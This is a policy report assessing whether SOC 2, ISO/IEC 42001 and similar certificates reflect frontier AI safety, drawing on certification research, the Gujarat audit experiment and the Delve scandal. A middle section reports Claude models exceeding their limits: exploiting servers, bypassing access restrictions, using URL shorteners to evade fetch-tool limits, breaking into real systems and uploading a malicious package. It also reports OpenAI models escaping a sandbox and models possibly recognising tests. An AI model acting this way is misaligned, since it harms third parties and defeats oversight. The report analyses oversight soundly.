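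Since 2024, developers have adopted RAND's scale of security levels as a yardstick. Google DeepMind's framework matches its capability levels to RAND's security levels. Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose AI can greatly speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met that capability threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

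Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It commits more firmly to maintaining or improving on its existing ASL-3 protections. In May 2025 Anthropic changed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and that the few employees able to steal it didn't change the risk much. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it wouldn't reassure someone worried about a rival state.

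Anthropic's security may well be better than this minimum, but a customer couldn't tell from the company's ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 report whether the engineer in the example would succeed there.

### A user asks for help with a biological weapon

The second threat is a paying user who logs in properly and asks a chatbot how to grow and spread a pathogen. If the chatbot helps, no SOC 2 or FedRAMP control has failed.

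The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has more to examine, because a developer must assess foreseeable misuse. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have trouble defending an assessment that didn't consider biological weapons. But the developer still chooses the tests and the pass mark, as Alder did.

Testing these safeguards is specialised work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system that it compared with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. An ISO auditor could confirm that Anthropic set the goal, wrote up the comparison and had the right person approve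 it. To judge whether the comparison was fair, the auditor would need to know how people break classifiers, which ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require.

Ordinary controls do help with one safeguard, Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, who may have legitimate reasons to ask about pathogens. It has to decide who qualifies, remove people who no longer do, and prevent engineers from turning off a classifier for everyone else by mistake. Accountants are good at testing standard access and change-approval controls like these. If the exemption list and the classifiers are inside the system boundary, a SOC 2 accountant could check the controls without knowing any biology.

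### An AI agent ignores its limits inside the company

Something like the third threat has already happened, on a small scale. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on its Claude models. Claude had done four kinds of things that Anthropic didn't intend:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
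- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used web-address shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't easily check this because it didn't name the organisations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

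Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that one model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

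Other developers have had similar trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several ordinary controls are relevant to these cases. A company can apply the access limits in SOC 2 criterion CC6.3 to an AI agent's account as it would to an employee's. ISO control A.6.2.8 concerns event logs, which were needed to reconstruct what Claude did. SOC 2 criterion CC9.2 covers risks from suppliers and partners, such as the outside partner that built all four tests in which Claude broke into real systems.

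Each of these controls has a gap, though. An accountant who inspected the fetch tool's settings would have seen its limits, but someone had to watch Claude or read the logs afterwards to learn that it could get past them with a shortened URL. A typical supplier review checks whether a partner has a security certificate and a plan for breaches. It might not check whether the partner's simulation had a live internet connection, which was what mattered here.

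Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, which turned up no others as serious. Accountants test incident response partly by checking how staff handled each incident on the company's list, and the January incident would have been missing from that list for about seven months.

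Most of this probably happened outside the scope of Anthropic's SOC 2 reports. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover more of it, since testing is part of an AI system's life cycle. If so, the certified AI management system didn't prevent the incidents, though it may have helped the company investigate them.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. An auditor could readily test this control by picking 20 alerts and checking that somebody read each one. Testing whether the classifier misses attempts is harder and would again need specialists.

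### The case for relevance

The best argument for the audits is that safety work depends on routine work being done properly. A company that doesn't know who can access its servers can't protect the model weights on them. If nobody recorded which version of a model was running when something went wrong, nobody can work out which safeguards it had.

Anthropic's policy partly overlaps with what these audits cover. For the less demanding of its two biological thresholds, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central controls on software updates and on other companies' applications. A security auditor would be familiar with both. Anthropic also names an officer responsible for the policy and lets staff report violations anonymously, to someone other than that officer if they prefer. Clause 5 and control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover the same subjects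 in less detail.

Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate and OpenAI's commitment to outside audits of its security controls as support for outside review in general. They acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a company's security arrangements could leak them. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They think the benefits may outweigh this risk, which seems right for audits of ordinary controls, where the auditor rarely needs access to the model weights.

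The argument shows that the controls are necessary, but not that the certificates are informative about research systems and unreleased models. It is strongest for controls that cover the whole company, such as a shared login system.

### The case against

The SOC 2 and FedRAMP criteria mainly concern protecting customers' data and keeping services running. A developer could meet all of them while building a model that nobody knows how to control. ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider purpose, but none of the three audits covers whether a company should build or release a particular model.

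Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These may be the company's two most important safety decisions that year. Its certificates required neither decision, and it would have kept them if it had continued training and releasing models as before.

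Even when an auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, the company can change those rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In the current version, Anthropic firmly commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

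Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world could end up less safe. People disagree about whether that justifies the change. As in the hypothetical case of Alder raising its limit from 9 to 14, an ISO auditor wouldn't need to take a side. The auditor could check whether Anthropic followed the policy's rules for revisions, which include board approval and a public record of changes.

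METR's review of Anthropic's risk report could disagree with the company about substance, which an ISO certificate has no place to record. METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report, using a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

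Companies and readers are wrong to treat these credentials as evidence about whether a model is safe. Anthropic does so to some extent when it lists its ISO certificate among the ways it assesses catastrophic risks. The audits themselves are not to blame, because accountants never offered to judge model safety and most would do it badly.

### Should auditors examine companies or models?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation, while much AI safety testing examines a model. Each approach picks up problems that the other misses.

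Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and the way its managers make safety decisions. They warn that examining only one component can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Some of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from more auditing, but the events of 2026 support their argument about internal use. One of the models that attacked outside systems was an internal research model, which a tester who examined only released products would never have seen.

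Anthropic's November documents show the same difference. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold for automated research, although it was uncertain. In the filing a day later, it wrote that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A tester with access only to Mythos 5.2 couldn't have reached the filing's conclusion.

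Model tests also depend on the developer's cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A company that refuses an ISO audit loses its certificate, so a certifier has slightly more leverage than a model tester, but only within the agreed scope. Even testers with access may see a model behave better than it normally would. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is partly why logs of a model's ordinary work are useful, but only someone with access to the company can read them.

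Interviewing Anthropic's managers would not have revealed one of the company's more worrying findings, because they presumably didn't know it until researchers ran an experiment. The researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

The main weakness of company-wide audits is timing, since a developer can release several models between yearly visits. AISI reported on Mythos 5 in early August 2026. Mythos 5.1 existed by early September and Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. An auditor who visited in July would have missed the release decisions for at least Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and might not sample either the next year.

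The rules also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In that time it revised the threshold for automated research twice and the threshold for new biological weapons once. An auditor checking a decision from April would first have to establish which version applied that day. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of whether the company follows its procedures, but that too happens only about once a year.

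Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They propose automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. FedRAMP's 20x route already requires automated monitoring of security settings. ISO requires certified companies to report important changes, which could prompt an extra review, but a much more capable model counts only if it also means a major change to the management system.

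## Does certification change how organisations behave?

Certification has improved conduct in some industries and made no measurable difference in others. Earning a safety certificate reduced injuries at American workplaces by an estimated 20%. In Mexico, regulators fined factories that had earned an environmental certificate about as often as similar factories without one. Hardly any evidence of this kind exists for ISO/IEC 42001, so the older standards are the best guide. They have the same basic design, in which an auditor checks an organisation's procedures and the organisation mostly sets its own targets.

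### Early evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Even Anthropic, which announced its certificate in January 2025, has not yet completed a three-year certification cycle.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025) is one company's own account of applying ISO/IEC 42001. TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain business with an in-house AI assistant, first matched the standard's requirements to procedures it already ran under ISO 27001. Its AI team also started a database of research on AI risks, which anyone in the company can read or search through the assistant, and chose metrics for how well the assistant works. The database and the metrics are real changes, but the matching exercise may have done little more than relabel existing procedures.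 There is no similar company to compare it with, so we can't tell whether TVS would have made the same changes without the standard.

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites several studies that report benefits from the standard, including better ethical governance, organisational learning and readiness for digital transformation. A company could achieve all three without reducing its number of harmful incidents.

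### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so certified and uncertified companies may have differed from the start, a problem researchers call selection. A well-run factory has good reason to apply because it already meets most of the requirements and can get the certificate cheaply. If it then has fewer accidents than uncertified factories, the certificate may not have contributed.

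Selection can also make a certificate look worse than it is in a simple comparison, if the certificate attracts companies with a bad record. Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, studied factories and other businesses in Mexico that obtained ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Businesses that regulators had fined in the previous three years were about twice as likely to get the certificate. They may have wanted to repair their reputation, or to fix the problem that had led to the fine.

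Researchers usually deal with selection through propensity score matching. They use characteristics such as size, industry and exports to estimate how likely each site was to seek a certificate, then match each certified site with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to seek one. Some then use the difference-in-differences method, which compares how the two groups changed over time. If injuries at a certified site fall from 20 a year to 14, while those at its uncertified match fall from 20 to 18, the estimated effect of the certificate is four fewer injuries a year, not six.

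Neither step can account for something the researchers didn't measure. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace dangerous machines in the same year. Injuries would then drop after certification even if the certificate itself had no effect.

### Pollution and fines

ISO 14001, published in 1996, requires a company to plan how it will manage its environmental effects, carry out the plan, check the results and correct problems, but it generally sets no limits on pollution.

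Two American studies found that certification improved behaviour. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without the certificate, after accounting for their past record and their decision to seek certification. *Covenants with weak swords* covers more than 3,000 major polluters regulated under the same law and reports that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did.

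Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons for the improvement, though they have no direct evidence for either. Some companies break the rules knowingly, and an outside auditor makes that harder. Others don't know what the rules require, and setting up a management system forces them to find out. They estimate that setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Companies pay this, they explain, because a certificate lets them benefit from the standard's good reputation, which they couldn't do if they made the same improvements without one.

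Blackman's results from Mexico are less encouraging. He compared 298 certified private businesses with matched uncertified ones from a pool of about 80,000. After certification, the certified businesses received an average of 0.023 fines a year, or roughly one fine a year for every 43 businesses. The difference between the two groups was close to zero under all five matching methods.

With so few fines, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Blackman calculates that he can rule out only reductions larger than 42% of the certified group's fine rate. Fines also depend on how often inspectors visit, and he had no data on inspections. To partly address this, he repeated the analysis on 2,278 large manufacturing plants, the kind Mexican inspectors targeted, and got much the same result.

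Auditors may explain part of the difference between the countries, since Blackman notes that they apply the standard more strictly in some places than in others. Results also vary within rich countries. Blackman cites a study of Canadian pulp and paper plants in which some kinds of water pollution rose with certification. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* that the effect depends on the country and the type of pollution. They also warn that a standard statistical correction for selection may not be enough, so there is reason to treat the favourable American results with some caution.

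### Injuries at work

The clearest favourable result comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that later became the basis for ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the paper estimated that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%, and cases serious enough to require a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

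Certified American workplaces are safer on average, so a buyer can learn something from this certificate without knowing how much of the difference is due to selection and how much to improvement. The same may not hold elsewhere. In a sample of 5,147 Spanish firms, the certificate was only loosely linked to lower accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse safety records.

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, had a much smaller effect on injuries. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that adopters were far less likely to go out of business. According to the working-paper version, the surviving adopters also grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not about safety, so it isn't surprising that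 the safety standard did more. If standards generally have the most effect on what they cover, a SOC 2 examination would be more likely to improve how a developer handles customers' data than how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

The effect of ISO 27001 or SOC 2 on security breaches is harder to measure. American employers record injuries and the government collects the figures, but a company may never discover a breach, or may keep it from the public, as OpenAI did in 2023. The results for pollution and injuries are only indirect evidence about the effect of security certificates.

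### Paperwork without practice

An organisation can adopt a standard's paperwork without changing its daily work, which researchers call decoupling. For example, an AI developer's written procedure might require an impact assessment before each release, but in practice someone fills in the form the week after the product team decides to release. An auditor who sampled four releases would find four complete forms. The procedure would appear to work unless the auditor compared the dates or asked the engineers what had happened.

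Research on ISO 14001 published in 2011 measured decoupling by assessing how well individual facilities had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a whole did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones, and only those that had implemented the standard well performed better.

Some companies also adopt the practice without the certificate. Blackman cites a 2005 study of American plants by King and colleagues, in which adopting an environmental management system reduced toxic emissions but certifying it did not reduce them further. A company that wants to manage AI risks better could therefore adopt most of ISO/IEC 42001 without an audit. For outsiders, the certificate is mainly useful as evidence that a company has adopted the standard's practices, and the 2011 results show that this evidence can be weak.

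Better auditing might strengthen certification's effect on behaviour. An auditor who spends longer with the engineers is more likely to notice a form that someone filled in late. But the auditor also needs a reason to report it, and the client paying for the audit would be unhappy with the report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the audit system that researchers later studied, each plant hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

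The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

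Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
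- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

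The other plants kept the old system. Because chance decided which plants got the new one, selection can't explain the difference between the groups.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but in the repeat readings 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that makes a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range.

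Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly and did so when the terms of the job rewarded accuracy.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the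 limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say for certain which ones mattered, but there are some clues. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those too. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a say in the choice.

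Duflo and colleagues point to similar problems in finance. One study they cite compares ratings of the same companies by two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### The market for fast SOC 2 reports

Many young companies need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will buy from them, and an industry now sells software to help them get one quickly. The software supplies standard policies and collects evidence for the accountant. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates that Drata, one of the larger sellers, had annual recurring revenue of $98 million in January 2025. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a fast SOC 2 package that includes Vanta, the product METR uses, costs around $5,000.

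In March 2026 one of these companies, Delve, faced accusations of selling fake compliance. It had raised $32 million from investors and was valued at $300 million. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver published what were described as leaked reports and a leaked spreadsheet, and alleged that the company hosted public pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the writer also accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending clients to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

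WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral says Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower.

The defence about templates is partly plausible. METR's genuine SOC 2 report also contains stock phrases that don't fit METR, and two companies that buy the same software may well have the same controls. But Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also describes an allegation that the auditors' conclusions were generated in advance. A template wouldn't excuse that, because an accountant who signs a conclusion written before the tests has not given an independent opinion.

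The allegations come mainly from one anonymous writer, and much of the commentary on them comes from companies that sell compliance products. Oliver had not verified the allegations when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but thought they were specific enough to take seriously. The best test would be to compare the leaked reports with each client's systems at the time.

Delve has already suffered consequences. WeMoral reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, cut ties and that a class action followed. Inc. reports that clients including the AI start-ups Wispr Flow and 11x said they were moving to competitors. AICPA's inquiry into anonymous allegations about a seller of SOC compliance services probably concerns Delve. Sacra expects the scandal to help established sellers such as Vanta, because Delve's clients need new reports.

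WeMoral says that Delve promised in days what normally takes six to twelve months. Speed alone doesn't prove a report is fake, since a very organised company might manage something close to that for a Type 1 report. But a company that has only just introduced its controls can't honestly get a Type 2 report in a week, because there would be too few records to test.

A low price is also a warning sign. Delve reportedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, and ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that nobody could do a legitimate audit at that price. In Gujarat, the researchers knew roughly what honest sampling cost and could show that the usual price was too low. The cost of an honest SOC 2 examination varies more, because it depends on the size of the system and how much evidence the software has already collected. Still, a fee that would cover only a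 few days of an accountant's time is a reason for a customer to ask what the accountant tested.

A start-up that buys a cheap report may not mind if the report is poor, because it mainly needs something to show its customers, whose data is at risk if the controls described in the report don't exist.

### What carries over to frontier AI developers?

A leading AI developer's auditors work on terms similar to those of the auditors who checked textile plants in Surat under Gujarat's old system.

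| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | SOC 2 and ISO audits of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Nobody, the assignment is random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | The regulator, but rarely in any depth | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Peer reviewers (SOC 2) or an accreditation body (accredited ISO certificates) |
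| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, from the second year | Not normally |
| Who receives the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, which decides which customers may see them |

The conflict of interest therefore applies here too, though it's hard to say how strong its effect is. An established accounting firm could lose its licence and reputation. The risk of losing their right to work didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, but the threat is more serious if other accountants really do inspect the firm's files. A famous client could make an auditor stricter or more lenient, because it would be embarrassing to miss a serious failure at OpenAI or Anthropic, but also to lose the account. The study of credit ratings suggests that auditors may be more lenient with clients who bring in more business.

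Gujarat's solution would suit some parts of these audits better than others. A second accountant could draw a new sample of departed employees and check when the developer closed their accounts, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. That would expose a fabricated or careless test. It wouldn't help with Alder, the hypothetical developer that accepts risk scores of up to 14, because Alder's auditor reported nothing false. Gujarat's plants couldn't change the legal pollution limit that auditors checked them against, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets each developer set its own limit for acceptable risk.

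The plants in Gujarat also had a strong reason to respond to honest reports, because a regulator read them and could cut off their electricity. An AI developer with a bad SOC 2 report might lose customers, and one that failed an ISO audit might lose its certificate. Whether those risks change its conduct depends on how much customers and governments care about the documents.

The 20% reduction in injuries is probably weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Injuries happen often enough for a manager to count them, find their causes and see whether a change has worked. A developer can learn in the same way from frequent, minor failures, such as late account closures or AI agents that ignore a restriction. But it can't learn this way how to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and reducing minor failures would not necessarily make one less likely.

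Size is less of an obstacle to applying these findings to large AI developers. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might be an effective policy. However, Potoski and Prakash suggest that one benefit is learning what the law requires, and an AI developer with a large legal department probably gains less from that. The older studies also report averages over hundreds or thousands of sites. Only six large AI developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or say they do, and any of them could be an exception to those averages.

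Decoupling could easily happen at these companies. A developer that reuses its ISO 27001 documents saves effort, but it can also more easily add AI to the paperwork without changing how its researchers work. Journalists watch the developers closely but can't normally see whether a team completed its risk assessment before or after a release. Employees can, so a good internal channel for reporting concerns may reveal decoupling better than public attention does.

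Frontier developers are much less likely than start-ups to buy a report like those Delve allegedly sold, since their large customers have the staff to read it critically. But frontier developers buy software from many smaller companies, and intruders have already reached data from OpenAI and Anthropic through suppliers' products. If a developer accepts a supplier's SOC 2 report without checking who signed it and what they tested, a fake report could leave a gap in the developer's security, even if the developer's own auditors do their job well.

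## What weight do laws and buyers give the certificates?

None of the European or American laws discussed here requires an AI developer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Buyers give these documents more weight, and many large companies want a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. A cloud service generally needs FedRAMP authorisation before federal agencies can use it. The government can still exclude a supplier for reasons that no FedRAMP assessor examined, as the Department of War did to Anthropic in March 2026.

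### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed standards at the European Commission's request. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

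Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but doing so shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which can still prove that a system breaks the law. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples is in the EU and its programmers build a tool for sorting emergency patients. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, and the hospital would probably count as the provider because it built the tool. It would have to persuade an inspector that its procedures are good enough, unless it followed a harmonised standard, in which case the inspector would have to show where they fall short. Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the underlying Azure model wouldn't help the hospital much in either case.

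### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide it

The Commission has not cited the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

The main gap concerns Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares the article with ISO/IEC 42001 item by item:

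| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 supplies, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design checks and tests for each AI system | Requirements for the company's process, with controls it can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Annex A controls that the company can select |
| Monitoring of the system once it is on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
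| Reporting of serious incidents under the Act | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and product assessors | Nothing |

BSI sells certification, so it gains if companies need a second standard, but its comparison is consistent with the text of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a certified company leave out a data control if it can justify doing so. A company can't leave out a legal duty that way. Much of the work done for ISO/IEC 42001 still carries over to the new European standard, which BSI presents as an addition, not a replacement.

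### The European standard after the delay

That standard is EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote it, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet the Act, especially Article 17. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

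By then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the duties that EN 18286 supports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A provider can adopt EN 18286 now, but for the next year it will mostly be preparing for a duty that doesn't yet apply. The standard covers only quality management, and CEN-CENELEC plans separate standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

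The Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system itself, but not Article 17. Smith, writing about the draft of EN 18286, said only that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. A provider that plans to rely on the standard should therefore check whether Article 17 is covered in the October decision and in the annex that links each clause of the standard to the Act.

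The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. EN 18286 was written for high-risk systems and doesn't cover them. Until a suitable harmonised standard exists, providers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance. A developer could offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as supporting evidence, but the certificate has no special status under these rules either.

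### Four American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers. The Colorado and Texas laws cover a much wider range of companies and deal with harms such as discrimination.

| Law | Does it mention standards? | Does it require an outside audit? | Does following a framework offer a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
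| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
| Colorado, AI Act as signed in 2024 | Yes, it names ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes, if the company also finds and fixes the violation |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Yes, it names a NIST document | No | Yes, if the company also finds the violation through its own review |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and describe its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 there, or explain why it prefers something else. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

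SB 53 can still give a certificate indirect legal force, because a developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the ISO example, promises in its framework to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If Alder let the certificate lapse, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken state law and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, just as they have a reason to limit the commitments behind a SOC 2 report.

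New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act treats standards in much the same way as SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's law went furthest. The version signed in 2024 gave a company accused of a violation a defence if it had discovered and cured the problem and was "otherwise in compliance with" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Lawmakers then postponed the law to June 2026 and moved to replace it with a narrower one, so companies would need to check whether the statute now in force still offers that defence.

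In Texas, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". ISO/IEC 42001 very likely qualifies, although the law doesn't name it.

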